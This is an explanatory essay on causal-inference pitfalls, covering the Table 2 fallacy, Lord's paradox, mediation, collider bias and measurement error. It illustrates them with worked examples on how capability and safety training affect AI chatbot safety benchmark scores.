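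This issue arises in Nakao and Takemoto's study of AI models. They tried to separate the "independent contributions" of a model's size, release date and family, and concluded that size and release date were the main determinants of safety among open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model's release date can affect its size, since developers' budgets and fashions change, but its size has little effect on when it is released. If the other variables control for the confounders, the coefficient for size is a total effect, while the coefficient for release date excludes any effect that date has through size. Size and date may both matter, as Nakao and Takemoto say, but comparing these coefficients would not show which matters more.

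### When controlling for capability is right

Suppose developers do more safety training on models that came out of pretraining more capable. Let *C* be capability after pretraining, with a variance of 1, and let *Z* be the amount of safety training a model then receives:

*Z* = 0.5*C* + noise

*S* = 5*C* + 4*Z* + noise

The noise in *Z* has variance 1, and neither noise term is related to anything else. Safety training does not change capability in this example, so capability is a confounder for safety training and cannot be a mediator.

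With enough models, a regression on both variables gives 5 for capability and 4 for safety training. The 4 is the total effect of a unit of safety training, so controlling for capability was right. An analyst who left capability out would get 6:

- The variance of safety training is 0.5² × 1 + 1 = 1.25.
- The covariance of capability and safety training is 0.5.
- A model with one more unit of safety training is therefore 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4 units more capable on average.
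- That extra capability adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 points, which the analyst would wrongly credit to the training.

Capability's coefficient of 5 is only its direct effect, because the regression holds safety training fixed. A model that is one unit more capable also gets half a unit more safety training, which adds another 4 × 0.5 = 2 points, so capability's total effect is 7. Someone who read the table as a ranking would think a unit of capability adds one point more than a unit of safety training, but their total effects differ by three points.

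The total of 7 also depends on how much safety training developers add. If a company built a model one unit more capable and gave it no extra safety training, its safety score would rise by only 5. Anyone who predicts a more capable model's safety from past models is assuming that developers will keep increasing the training as they have so far.

Controlling for capability is right here, but residualizing the safety scores would still shrink the estimate from 4 to 3.2, because capability explains a fifth of the variance in safety training.

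As in the stroke study, an unmeasured cause can bias one coefficient without biasing the other. Suppose nobody has measured the quality of the pretraining data. Each unit of quality adds 3 points of safety directly, and models that are one unit more capable have data that is half a unit better on average. The coefficient for capability rises to 5 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5, although capability's direct effect is still 5. The coefficient for safety training stays at 4, because data quality is related to the amount of training only through capability. But if developers who filtered their data carefully also did more safety training at every level of capability, the coefficient for safety training would be biased too.

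The error is not always large. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* measured it in data on nearly three million births in California. The main regression estimated the effect of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, on the risk of premature birth. It also included earlier premature births, alcohol abuse and the mother's education. The estimate for an earlier premature birth rose by 10% when it was recalculated as a total effect. The risk ratio for alcohol abuse fell by 23% after adjustment for drug abuse, which the main regression had left out. The estimate for education hardly changed.

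### Overlapping measures of the same thing

Interpreting every coefficient the same way causes a further problem when several variables partly measure the same thing. Green and Popham (2019), in *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position*, call this the mutual adjustment fallacy. Health researchers often put education, occupation and income into one regression and describe each coefficient as that variable's independent effect. But all three partly reflect a person's general social and economic standing. If each coefficient represents only what is unique to one measure, none represents this general standing, and the analysis implicitly assumes that it doesn't affect health.

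Green and Popham illustrated the problem with data on 1,248 people aged 35 in the west of Scotland, about 6% of whom rated their health as poor. The figures below are odds ratios, which compare the odds of poor health with and without each disadvantage. The last column adjusts each measure only for the measures that affect it, on the assumption that education affects occupation and both affect income.

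| Disadvantage | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the other two | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low education | 2.43 | 1.44 | 2.43 |
| Manual occupation | 2.79 | 1.99 | 2.33 |
| Low income | 2.48 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Education has the smallest estimate when all three measures are adjusted for one another and the largest when each estimate is a total effect. This shows that a ranking can reverse without any change in the data. The sample is too small to establish the true order, because the interval around education's estimate of 1.44 runs from 0.72 to 2.85.

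Capability benchmarks overlap even more obviously. Suppose a model's general ability adds 6 points of safety per unit and specialized skills add nothing. Tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding each measure general ability plus a skill of their own, and general ability and the three skills each have a variance of 1. A regression of safety on the three test scores gives each a coefficient of 1.5. Someone looking for independent effects would conclude that knowledge, mathematics and coding each help a little, when the whole effect comes from the general ability they share.

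Adding more tests makes this worse. With 12 tests of the same kind, each coefficient falls to about 0.46, and in a modest sample an analyst might find none of them statistically significant, even though general ability still adds 6 points per unit. To avoid the problem, Ren and colleagues combine their benchmarks into one capability score, and Wang and colleagues average two standardized tests. A single score captures what the tests have in common, but the analyst still has to decide whether to control for it.

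The fallacy can recur if the regression also includes the computing power used in training, the number of parameters and the release date. Computing power affects safety partly by making models more capable, so if the regression controls for a capability score, the coefficient on computing power leaves out that part of the effect. A coefficient near zero would not show that extra computing power has no effect on safety.

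### Presenting the results

Researchers disagree about whether to print the coefficients for control variables. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, advises against it when the aim is to estimate one treatment's effect, because the other coefficients have no meaning for that purpose. Westreich and Greenland also suggest showing only the main treatment and listing the controls in a footnote. The space saved could go to estimates of the same effect under different causal assumptions. But they acknowledge that other researchers may need the direct effects, for example to work out how wrong a study that never measured smoking could be.

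Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, are more willing to keep the full table when a study is exploratory. They want researchers to describe the numbers as associations within the fitted model and to avoid phrases such as "independent risk factor". That suits a first survey of which models behave safely, but a developer deciding what to change needs to know what causes safe behavior.

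For a study with more than one treatment of interest, each question needs its own regression. Results from the safety-training example could appear like this:

| Question | Controls | Points per unit | Kind of effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does more safety training do? | Capability after pretraining | 4 | Total |
| What does more capability do, if developers adjust safety training as usual? | None | 7 | Total |
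| What does more capability do, if safety training stays the same? | Amount of safety training | 5 | Direct |

Green and Popham recommend that authors also state the causal order they assume, because a reader who assumes a different one will interpret the same coefficients differently. In this table, capability is measured after pretraining and before safety training. If the analyst had measured capability only in the finished models, and safety training had changed it, the figure in the first row would be a direct effect.

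## Lord's paradox: two analyses of the same scores, two answers

In 1967, the psychometrician Frederic Lord described two analysts who look at the same scores but disagree about which group improved more. They disagree because only one of them adjusts for a difference between the groups. An analyst of safety scores likewise has to choose whether to adjust for capability. Pearl (2016) reprints Lord's story in *Lord's Paradox Revisited* and resolves the paradox with causal diagrams.

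A university weighs its students in September and again in June to find out how its dining hall food affects them and whether the effect differs by sex. The men are heavier on average. Many students gain or lose weight during the year, but the average for each sex is the same in June as in September.

One statistician compares the average changes. Both are zero, so he sees no sign that the food affected men and women differently. The other uses analysis of covariance, a regression that compares the June weights of men and women who weighed the same in September. Among these students, the men gain more than the women. Lord thought both calculations were correct, and concluded that researchers could not count on any statistical method to allow for initial differences between groups.

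### The same puzzle with safety scores

Suppose developers A and B each have many chatbots, and each chatbot gets a safety score at its first release and another at its second. A's chatbots average 80 at both releases, and B's average 60 at both. Among each developer's chatbots, one that scored a point higher at its first release scores half a point higher, on average, at its second.

An analyst who compares changes finds an average of zero for both developers. An analyst who adjusts for the first score predicts a second score of 40 + 0.5 × the first score for A's chatbots, and 30 + 0.5 × the first score for B's:

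| First score | A's average second score | B's average second score | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 70 | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| 80 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

At every starting score, A's chatbots finish an average of 10 points ahead of B's. Miller and Chapman (2001), in *Misunderstanding Analysis of Covariance*, attribute the adjusted result in Lord's story to regression toward the mean. A score of 70 is low for one of A's chatbots and high for one of B's. Unusual scores are partly luck, so a chatbot's next score tends to be closer to its developer's average. Of the chatbots that start at 70, A's rise to 75 on average and B's fall to 65.

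Pearl explains that A's chatbots can gain more than B's at every starting score and yet gain no more overall because the two groups have different mixes of starting scores. Most of A's chatbots start near 80, where A's average gain is close to zero. Most of B's start near 60, where B's average gain is also close to zero.

### Whether the group caused the starting score

Pearl treats the group as the cause. In Lord's story, sex affects September weight, which affects June weight, so September weight is a mediator. In the safety version, the developer affects a chatbot's first score, which affects its second. Three numbers describe these effects:

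- *a* = 20 is the developer's effect on the first score.
- *c* = 0.5 is the share of a difference in first scores that carries over to the second.
- *b* = 10 is the developer's direct effect on the second score.

The gap in second scores is *b* + *ac* = 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A chatbot's gain is its second score minus its first, so the effect on gain is this gap minus the gap in first scores:

total effect on gain = *b* + *ac* − *a* = *b* − *a*(1 − *c*) = 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0

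direct effect on gain = *b* = 10

Half of A's 20-point lead disappears between releases, but something else A does, such as more safety testing, adds 10 points. Comparing changes gives the total effect and adjusting gives the direct effect, so Pearl considers both analysts right.

He reaches a different conclusion about Wainer and Brown's version of the story, in which two dining halls serve different diets and heavier students tend to choose hall B. September weight is a confounder here because it precedes the choice of hall and influences it. The analyst who adjusts for it is right, and the analyst who compares changes is wrong.

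The safety scores fit this version if A and B are two training programmes that developers can buy. Teams whose chatbots average 80 choose programme A, and teams whose chatbots average 60 choose programme B. If the programmes were equally good, the 20-point gap would shrink to 10 points in the second scores. It is still 20 points, so programme A added 10 points more than programme B, even though the average change was zero in both.

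Paul Holland and Donald Rubin had given a more cautious answer in 1983. As Pearl recounts, they tried several assumptions about what students would have weighed on another diet, and found that the diet's effect could be larger for men or for women depending on the assumption. Because Lord's data came from only one diet, Holland and Rubin could not use the data to determine which assumption was true.

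The safety scores have the same limitation. If the chatbots would have kept their first scores without further work, neither developer's work made any difference on average. If they would all have followed B's line, A's chatbots would have averaged 70, so A's work added 10 points and B's added none. Pearl accepts that any causal answer needs an assumption that can't be tested with the data. But he thinks a diagram of which variables affect which is often enough, without a formula for how the scores would have changed without that work.

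### Many models but only two groups

A diagram does not determine how large an adjustment to make. Senn, in *Rothamsted Statistics meets Lord's Paradox*, agrees that comparing changes is wrong in the dining-hall version but does not agree that adjusting must be right. The analyst estimates the slope of June weight on September weight among students in the same hall, then uses it to adjust a difference between halls, where the slope could be different.

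In the programme example, a chatbot's individual ups and downs might fade by half while the difference between the two sets of teams lasts. The gap would then have stayed at 20 points even if the programmes were equally good, so programme A's true advantage would be zero instead of 10. With only two groups, we cannot tell from the data which slope applies.

Senn also objects to the lack of replication. A study with 100 students in each of two halls has only one hall per diet, so its data cannot separate the effect of a diet from anything else particular to its hall. Spreading the same 200 students over 20 halls would let researchers measure how much halls on the same diet differ, which they need to know to estimate the uncertainty in the diet's effect.

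In a later post, *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing*, Senn simulated 20 pairs of halls in which one diet made students 5 kg lighter than the other. He also let the halls differ for other reasons. After adjustment for starting weight, many pairs gave a statistically significant result in favour of one diet, and many gave one in favour of the other. When he removed the extra differences between halls, all 20 pairs favoured the right diet.

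In a comment on that post, Pearl agreed that the usual standard error would almost certainly be wrong. He considered this a side issue, because Lord's two analysts would still disagree even with data on infinitely many students. Senn replied that more students would not help without more halls.

Pearl is right that replication does not explain the paradox, but Senn's objection matters for anyone comparing AI developers. A study of two developers has only two groups, however many models it tests, and the developers probably differ in their data, budgets and customers as well as their safety methods. Researchers would learn more about a method by testing it at 20 developers, or by assigning it at random to some of one developer's models.

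### What a change score subtracts

Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2026), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, find it unsatisfying to say that the two analysts ask different questions. They argue that a researcher who asks about an effect on change usually wants to know how group membership affected the outcome after the first measurement, excluding random fluctuation and whatever the starting value had already determined. In Lord's story, this is the direct effect of sex on June weight at a fixed September weight. Either analysis could estimate it under the right conditions, but otherwise the two tend to err in opposite directions.

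Comparing changes subtracts the whole starting gap, although only part of it carries over. In the safety example, it subtracts 20 points when only 10 carry over, and the extra 10 cancel the 10-point direct effect. This extra subtraction is the *a*(1 − *c*) term in Pearl's formula. Pearl counts it as part of the total effect on gain, whereas Tennant and colleagues count it as bias.

Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. The zero shows that the gap between A and B did not change. It doesn't follow that their work between releases was equally effective, because B's chatbots would have narrowed the gap if A had not added 10 points.

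Adjusting also has a weakness, because it relies on an accurate starting measurement. Tennant and colleagues simulated men and women whose weights differed by 12 kg at both times, with a true direct effect of 6 kg. Comparing changes gave an estimate of 0 kg, while adjusting for true starting weight gave the correct 6 kg. Adjusting for a single imperfect measurement gave 7.8 kg, and adjusting for the average of two gave 7 kg.

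Safety benchmarks are noisy too. Suppose that noise accounts for three eighths of the variation in first scores within each developer. The observed slope of 0.5 would then reflect a true slope of 0.8, because noise in the first scores flattens the slope. Of the original 20 points, 16 would carry over, and A's direct effect would be 4 points instead of 10.

If researchers assign the treatment at random, the groups start out alike on average and both analyses estimate the same effect, though adjusting is usually more precise. Comparing changes can work without random assignment if the groups' average scores would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Tennant and colleagues warn that this assumption fails whenever group membership affects the starting score or the starting score influences who joins which group.

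### Capability in place of the earlier score

The analogy with capability controls is imperfect, because Lord's analysts adjust for an earlier value of the outcome. An analyst can subtract September weight from June weight to get the change in weight, but subtracting a capability score from a safety score would not measure a change.

Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, use this difference to dispute the claim that Lord's and Simpson's paradoxes are the same. In Simpson's paradox, an association changes or reverses when the analyst accounts for a third variable. In one of their examples, a less invasive procedure for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%, yet open surgery did better for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). The outcome measured is treatment success, whether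 or not the analyst accounts for stone size.

In Lord's paradox, one analyst studies the change and the other the final value. Nickerson and Brown show that comparing changes is equivalent to a regression that fixes the slope on the starting value at 1, while analysis of covariance estimates that slope. Pearl treats Lord's paradox as a version of Simpson's. By Nickerson and Brown's definitions, comparing safety scores with and without a capability control belongs with Simpson's paradox.

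Pearl's reasoning still applies. Lord returned to the problem in 1969 with two different variables, the aptitude scores of new students and their later grades. In a version with capability, the chatbots of developers A and B both average 70 on safety, but A's average 2 on capability and B's average 0. Among each developer's chatbots, one more unit of capability goes with 5 more points of safety.

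An analyst who compares the safety scores finds no difference between A and B, but one who adjusts for capability finds that B is 10 points ahead. At a capability score of 1, for example, A's chatbots average 65 and B's average 75.

If the developer affects capability and capability affects safety, then *a* = 2, *c* = 5 and *b* = −10 for A relative to B. There is no starting score to subtract, so the total effect is *b* + *ac* = −10 + 2 × 5 = 0. A customer would get equally safe chatbots from either developer. B's lead of 10 estimates how the chatbots would compare if they were equally capable, and its meaning depends on how they became equally capable.

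### What "equally capable" means

Comparing chatbots with the same capability score means comparing A's weaker products with B's stronger ones, just as the earlier adjustment compared weaker trained models with stronger untrained ones. An analyst might also use the result to predict what would happen if B made its chatbots as capable as A's. Suppose longer pretraining raises safety by 5 points for each unit of capability, while extra training on computer code raises it by only 1. Adding two units of capability would bring B's average safety score to 80 with longer pretraining and 72 with code training. The regression predicts 80 in both cases because it uses the slope among existing chatbots. An analyst who wants to predict how safe B's chatbots would be at A's level of capability therefore needs to specify how B would make them more capable.

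In other cases, capability is part of the treatment, so making the groups equal in capability would remove some of the treatment. Miller and Chapman give the example of comparing how well third and fourth graders play basketball while adjusting for age. Being older is so much a part of being in fourth grade that the adjusted comparison means very little. They also repeat a statistics textbook's joke that the Himalayas and the Catskills are equally high after adjusting for air pressure.

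Whether an adjustment removes part of the treatment can depend on one's theory of the treatment. Miller and Chapman discuss depression, which often occurs with anxiety. If the two occur together only because of a general severity that is not specific to depression, adjusting for anxiety may leave a cleaner measure of depression. But if the negative emotion they share is central to depression, the adjustment removes part of the depression.

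Training chatbots to work out what people mean raises the same question. If their capability scores rose only because the developer added mathematics problems to the training run, comparing chatbots of equal capability could isolate the effect of the training in understanding people. But if the scores rose because the chatbots now understand people better, that comparison leaves out what this training achieved.

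Miller and Chapman go too far when they reject most adjustments for real differences between groups. Overall and Woodward proposed allowing an adjustment whenever the group could not have caused the difference. Miller and Chapman generally reject this because the adjustment attributes everything the control variable shares with the group to the control variable, though they accept it when researchers assign people to groups by their scores on that variable. But base capability's own effect on safety should be attributed to base capability, so controlling for it is right when stronger base models receive more safety training.

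### The debate over adjusting for IQ

Researchers who study developmental disorders have long argued over a similar control. Children with spina bifida or a learning disability often have lower IQ scores than other children, and reviewers often ask researchers to adjust for IQ when comparing the groups on memory or another skill. Dennis, Francis and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why IQ is not a covariate in cognitive studies of neurodevelopmental disorders* that this adjustment is generally unjustified.

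Their main reason is that the disorder is present from early development, so every IQ score comes after it and partly reflects it. They contrast this with studies of adults who lose language after a brain injury. Researchers in those studies do not adjust for IQ measured after the injury, because the same damage can lower both IQ and language. Pretraining resembles the children's disorders in that no capability score predates it.

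Dennis and colleagues also describe misleading results from such controls. In one set of simulations, adjusting for education made people with alcoholism appear to perform better than the comparison group. Adjustment can also mislead when the two tests share a task. Repeating digits backwards was once part of a standard children's IQ test, and other test batteries used it to measure working memory. Adjusting that measure of working memory for IQ would partly adjust the task for itself. The same would happen to a safety benchmark if the capability score included similar questions.

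They still accept adjusting for a mediator when the researcher wants the direct effect and can defend a causal account of how the variables are related. In *What can autism and dyslexia tell us about intelligence?*, Anderson argues that theories of developmental disorders should give general intelligence an explicit role. Anderson attributes low IQ scores in autism to the widespread effects of the deficit that causes autism, so IQ belongs in the theory even though it is a consequence of the disorder.

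*A comparison of subset selection and analysis of covariance* uses examples from neuropsychology and concludes that the blanket rejection of analysis of covariance in parts of psychology is unjustified. The alternative it examines, selecting similar people from each group, has less statistical power. Selection also has the same problem of interpretation, because a researcher who picks only children with equal IQs has still decided to hold IQ fixed.

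*Empirical implications of matching children with Specific Language Impairment* (2019) argues that the choice of comparison group determines what a study can show. Matching these children with others of the same age shows whether they perform below the level expected for their age. Matching on nonverbal IQ instead compares them with children who have similar nonverbal scores.

An analyst can likewise compare a new chatbot with others released at the same time or with others of equal capability. Suppose the new chatbot scores 75 on safety, while other new chatbots average 70 and equally capable ones average 80. It is safer than the average new chatbot a customer could choose instead, but less safe than its capability would predict.

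## What it takes to estimate a direct effect

Someone who compares equally capable chatbots may want to know how much safety a training method adds apart from making models more capable. This direct effect is harder to estimate than the total effect. In the example where a new method adds 14 points of safety, an analyst can find the 14 points by comparing models trained with and without the method, if developers chose at random which models got it. To find the 4 points that do not come through capability, the analyst also has to know how capability affects safety, which is harder to estimate because nobody assigned capability at random.

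In that example the method raises capability by 2 units, so with enough models, a regression on training and capability gives

estimated direct effect = 14 − 2 × slope

where the slope is the regression's weight on capability. The correct slope is 5, which gives 4. Random assignment protects the 14 and the 2 but not the slope, so an analyst with a perfect experiment on training can still get the direct effect badly wrong.

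### Controlled and natural effects

"Direct effect" has more than one meaning. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, credits the modern definitions to James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992 and to Judea Pearl in 2001. Let *S*(*t*, *c*) be the safety score a model would have with training *t* and capability *c*, where *t* is 1 with the new method and 0 without it. Let *C*(1) and *C*(0) be the capability the same model would reach with and without the method. Each effect is the average, over many models, of a difference between two scores:

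| Effect | Difference | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | *S*(1, *C*(1)) − *S*(0, *C*(0)) | Training changes, and capability changes with it |
| Controlled direct | *S*(1, *c*) − *S*(0, *c*) | Training changes while every model has the same capability *c* |
| Natural direct | *S*(1, *C*(0)) − *S*(0, *C*(0)) | Training changes while each model keeps the capability it would have had without the method |
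| Natural indirect | *S*(0, *C*(1)) − *S*(0, *C*(0)) | Models go without the method but get the capability it would have given them |

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the controlled direct effect, which compares treated and untreated patients who all take the same dose of aspirin. A manufacturer that hopes to remove the side effect needs the natural direct effect, because without the headaches each patient would take their usual amount of aspirin.

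The natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one person. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because the patient would not take aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is positive if the doctor prescribes aspirin with or without the drug.

Natural effects are harder to measure. Pearl recounts that Robins and Greenland pointed out that researchers would have to test each patient twice, first without the drug to see how much aspirin the patient takes, then with the drug and that same amount of aspirin. Pearl (2014) writes in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years, until his 2001 paper set out assumptions under which they could estimate these effects from data.

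Unlike doctors, AI developers can copy a base model, apply the method to one copy and leave the other alone, which gives them both *C*(1) and *C*(0) for the same model. But they also need *S*(1, *C*(0)), the safety score of a model that has had the training without the extra capability. To observe that, they would have to remove the extra capability without changing anything else that affects safety.

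### When training and capability reinforce each other

In the 14-point example, the controlled and natural direct effects are both 4. They can differ when capability makes the training work better, as experiments with reasoning suggest it sometimes does. Suppose a method teaches models to consider who might get hurt, and only capable models can work out the answer reliably. These are the rates of safe behaviour:

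| | Low capability | High capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 50% | 52% |
| Trained | 60% | 85% |

The method also moves models from low to high capability, so their rate of safe behaviour rises from 50% to 85%, a total effect of 35 points. The controlled direct effect is 10 points at low capability and 33 at high capability. The natural direct effect is 10, because without the method the models would have stayed at low capability. Giving untrained models the extra capability adds only 2 points, which is the natural indirect effect.

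The direct 10 and the indirect 2 leave 23 points unexplained. These appear only when a model has both the training and the capability:

85 − 60 − 52 + 50 = 23

Researchers disagree about whether the 23 points belong to the indirect effect. VanderWeele measures the indirect effect among trained models, which gives 85 − 60 = 25 and lets the direct and indirect effects add up to 35. Pearl measures it among untrained models, which gives 2, and objects to defining the indirect effect as whatever the direct effect leaves over. He treats the two numbers as answers to separate questions. Capability alone explains 2 of the 35 points (6%), but without the rise in capability, 25 of them (71%) would disappear. A careful analyst could therefore give either figure for how much of the gain was "just capability".

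In Pearl's example, a school programme that also leads students to do more homework raises the pass rate by 46 percentage points. If students did no more homework than before, the programme would still add 32 points. A school that dropped the programme but got students to do the same extra homework would gain only 3.5. Similarly, in the chatbot example, a developer that raised capability by the same amount without the safety training would gain 2 points instead of 35.

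A regression on training and capability hides this if it has no term for their combination. It gives training a single coefficient, a weighted average of 10 and 33 whose weights depend on which models the analyst tested. In a sample with equal numbers of trained and untrained models, the coefficient is about 15 if 10% of the untrained models and 50% of the trained ones are highly capable. It is about 28 if those shares are 50% and 90%. The four rates in the table are the same in both samples, and neither coefficient equals the effect at any level of capability.

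*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* describes this as a limitation of traditional mediation methods, which assume that the treatment and the mediator do not interact. The remedy is to add the product of the two variables to the regression. With low capability coded as 0 and high capability as 1, the table becomes

rate of safe behaviour = 50 + 10*T* + 2*C* + 23*TC*

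and an analyst can calculate every effect from the coefficients. This works only if the sample includes some trained models of low capability and some untrained models of high capability. If the method makes every model highly capable, nobody can observe the 60%, and the direct effect at low capability has to come from an assumption.

### The conditions for a causal interpretation

Even a regression with the right terms can give the wrong answer if something else affects both capability and safety. VanderWeele lists four conditions for estimating natural direct and indirect effects. Applied to safety training, they are:

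- **Training and safety:** the analyst has controlled for every common cause of which models get the method and how safely they behave.
- **Capability and safety:** the analyst has controlled for every common cause of a model's capability and its safety.
- **Training and capability:** the analyst has controlled for every common cause of which models get the method and how capable they become.
- **No side effects on common causes:** the method does not itself change any common cause of capability and safety.

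Estimating a controlled direct effect requires only that there be no unmeasured common causes of training and safety, or of capability and safety. Assigning the training method at random ensures that it shares no common cause with safety or capability. Capability and safety can still have common causes, because models trained with the same method differ in capability for other reasons that may also affect safety.

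VanderWeele uses a randomized trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression to show what can go wrong. After three months, the patients who received therapy had fewer symptoms, but more of them were also taking antidepressants. The question was whether therapy helped only by getting people to take the drugs. If so, a cheaper programme could have concentrated on that.

When VanderWeele put therapy and antidepressants into one regression, the results suggested that antidepressants made depression worse and that therapy's direct effect was larger than its total effect. Researchers had randomized only the therapy. Patients and doctors chose the antidepressants, and the results probably arose because people with greater troubles, such as a bereavement, were more likely to take them.

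### A hidden cause of capability and safety

For chatbots, the quality of the pretraining data could play the part of those troubles. Better data might make a model more capable and also give it fewer examples of harmful behaviour to imitate. Let *U* be data quality, which the analyst has not measured, and extend the 14-point example:

*C* = 2*T* + *U* + noise

*S* = 60 + 4*T* + 5*C* + 4*U* + noise

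*U* and the noise in capability each have mean 0 and variance 0.5, so capability still has a variance of 1 among models with the same training. Developers still assign the method at random. Its total effect is still 14 and its direct effect 4, but a regression on training and capability now estimates the direct effect as zero.

At a capability score of 1, trained models are again one unit below their group's average and untrained models are one unit above theirs. Data quality accounts for half of the variation within each group, so the trained models' data is on average 0.5 units worse than usual and the untrained models' data is 0.5 units better. This one-unit gap lowers the trained models' safety by 4 points relative to the untrained models, which cancels the 4 points that training adds directly.

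Capability is a collider here, since training and data quality both affect it. Pearl explains that adjusting for a mediator only matches cases with equal values of the mediator. This does not disable the paths that run through the mediator, and it creates new associations even when the treatment is random.

The slope shows the same error. Each extra unit of capability comes with half a unit of data quality, which adds 2 points of safety, so the regression gives capability a slope of 7 instead of 5. The estimated direct effect is then 14 − 2 × 7 = 0. Residualizing the safety scores using one line fitted to all the models also gives a gap of zero.

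A stronger hidden cause can reverse the sign of the estimate. If each unit of data quality added 8 points of safety, the slope would be 9 and the estimated direct effect −4, so a method with a real direct benefit would appear harmful. The bias can also make the method look better than it is. Suppose *U* is instead the amount of unfiltered web text in the training data, which makes models more capable but lowers safety by 4 points per unit. The slope then falls to 3 and the estimate rises to 8. An analyst who does not know what the hidden cause is cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

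Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, warn political scientists about the habit of controlling for a variable on the causal path to see whether an effect disappears. The *Supplemental Information for Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* includes a simulation in which the treatment has no direct or total effect on the outcome, but another variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. A regression on treatment alone correctly shows no effect. Adding the mediator produces an apparent effect of about 0.35 per unit of treatment. So an effect that remains after controlling for capability may have been created by the control.

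### Errors in the capability score

The capability score is also an imperfect measure of ability. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* says that researchers have paid much less attention to measurement error in mediators than to confounding. Its example is educational tests, which measure the abilities of interest only indirectly. Benchmarks have the same weakness, because a model's score also depends on which questions the benchmark includes and how the analyst words the prompts.

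If the capability score in the original example, without the hidden cause, has a reliability of 0.8 among models with the same training, then true ability accounts for 80% of the variance in their scores and random error for the rest. A model that scores one unit higher than another with the same training is then only 0.8 units more capable on average. The slope on the score is therefore 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the estimated direct effect is 14 − 2 × 4 = 6 instead of 4. Two points that came through capability are counted as part of the direct effect. With a reliability of 0.5, the estimate would be 9.

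VanderWeele explains that when the treatment and mediator do not interact, random error in measuring a continuous mediator makes the indirect effect look smaller and the direct effect look larger. Developers who want to show that their safety gains go beyond capability would therefore benefit from a noisy measure of capability, whether or not they intend to.

An analyst can correct the slope if the reliability is known. Dividing the estimated slope of 4 by 0.8 gives the true slope of 5, and the estimated direct effect returns to 4. The correction requires the reliability among models with the same training, which is lower than the reliability across all models. In this example, true capability has a variance of 2 across all models because training spreads them out, so the overall reliability is 0.89. An analyst who used that figure would correct too little and estimate the direct effect as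 5.

*Addendum on Lord's Paradox* applies similar reasoning to Lord's students, treating each weighing as a noisy measure of long-run weight. It concludes that the adjusted figure is not a causal effect of any kind, because the September reading captures only part of what determines later weight. Similarly, a chatbot's behaviour depends on its ability, not on the capability score used to measure it.

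Errors from different sources can partly cancel. If data quality is hidden and the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, the slope is 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 and the estimated direct effect is 2.8. By luck, that is closer to the truth than the estimate of zero from a perfectly reliable score.

### Subtracting capability at the right slope

Some common causes of capability and safety are easy to adjust for. If the analyst in the earlier example had measured data quality, adding it to the regression would have given the correct direct effect of 4. But this adjustment does not work for a common cause that the method itself changes.

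Suppose the new method teaches models to check their drafts before answering. Checking makes them more capable, because they catch mistakes, and also makes them safer in other ways, because they catch harmful advice. Let *Z* measure how much a model checks:

*Z* = *T* + noise

*C* = *T* + *Z* + noise

*S* = 60 + 5*C* + 4*Z* + noise

The noise terms in *Z* and *C* each have variance 0.5. The method raises capability by 2 units and checking by 1, so its total effect is 5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 14, as before. Ten of those points come through capability. The other 4 come through checking and bypass capability, so they are the direct effect.

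The estimated direct effect is zero whether the analyst leaves checking out of the regression or includes it. Leaving it out inflates the slope on capability to 7, the same kind of error as with data quality. Including it gives the correct slope of 5 but holds checking fixed, which removes the route by which the method directly improves safety. Zhou and Wodtke (2018), in *A Regression-with-Residuals Method for Estimating Controlled Direct Effects*, describe this dilemma and compare ways to avoid it.

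One way is sequential g-estimation, which Acharya and colleagues adapted from biostatistics for political scientists. It uses two regressions:

- Regress safety on training, capability and checking, and keep only the slope on capability, which is 5.
- Subtract 5*C* from each model's safety score, then regress what remains on training alone.

After the subtraction, each score is 60 + 4*Z* plus noise. Trained models have one more unit of checking on average, so the second regression gives the correct direct effect of 4.

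Sequential g-estimation resembles residualizing a safety score, since both subtract a multiple of capability, but they use different slopes. Residualizing uses the slope of a single line fitted to all the models. That slope is 7 here because it includes some of the effect of checking, and subtracting 7*C* reduces the gap to zero. Sequential g-estimation uses the slope among models with the same training and the same amount of checking.

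Zhou and Wodtke instead predict checking from training and keep the residual, which is how much more or less a model checks than others with the same training. A regression of safety on training, capability and this residual also gives 4. The two methods always give the same answer in simple cases like this one. Zhou and Wodtke prefer residuals when the mediator's effect depends on a variable like checking, as when capability improves safety more in models that check their work. Sequential g-estimation is hard to use in such cases, so researchers usually assume that the mediator's effect doesn't depend on such variables.

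That assumption made a large difference in a study of whether countries whose ancestors farmed with ploughs now have fewer women in politics. National income may be a mediator, and oil revenue is one of several variables that could affect both income and women's political participation. Zhou and Wodtke estimated that, at average income, full historical plough use lowers women's share of political positions by 8.6 percentage points. When they let the effect of income vary with oil revenue, the estimate grew to 12.8 points.

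Neither method can adjust for something nobody measured. In the earlier example with hidden data quality, sequential g-estimation would find a slope of 7, subtract 7*C* and give an estimate of zero, as the ordinary regression does. It also doesn't correct for errors in the capability score, which can bias the estimate more here than in a simpler regression. In the checking example, the same random error that raised an estimate from 4 to 6 would raise it to 7.3, because checking already predicts some of the variation in capability and random error makes up a larger share of what remains.

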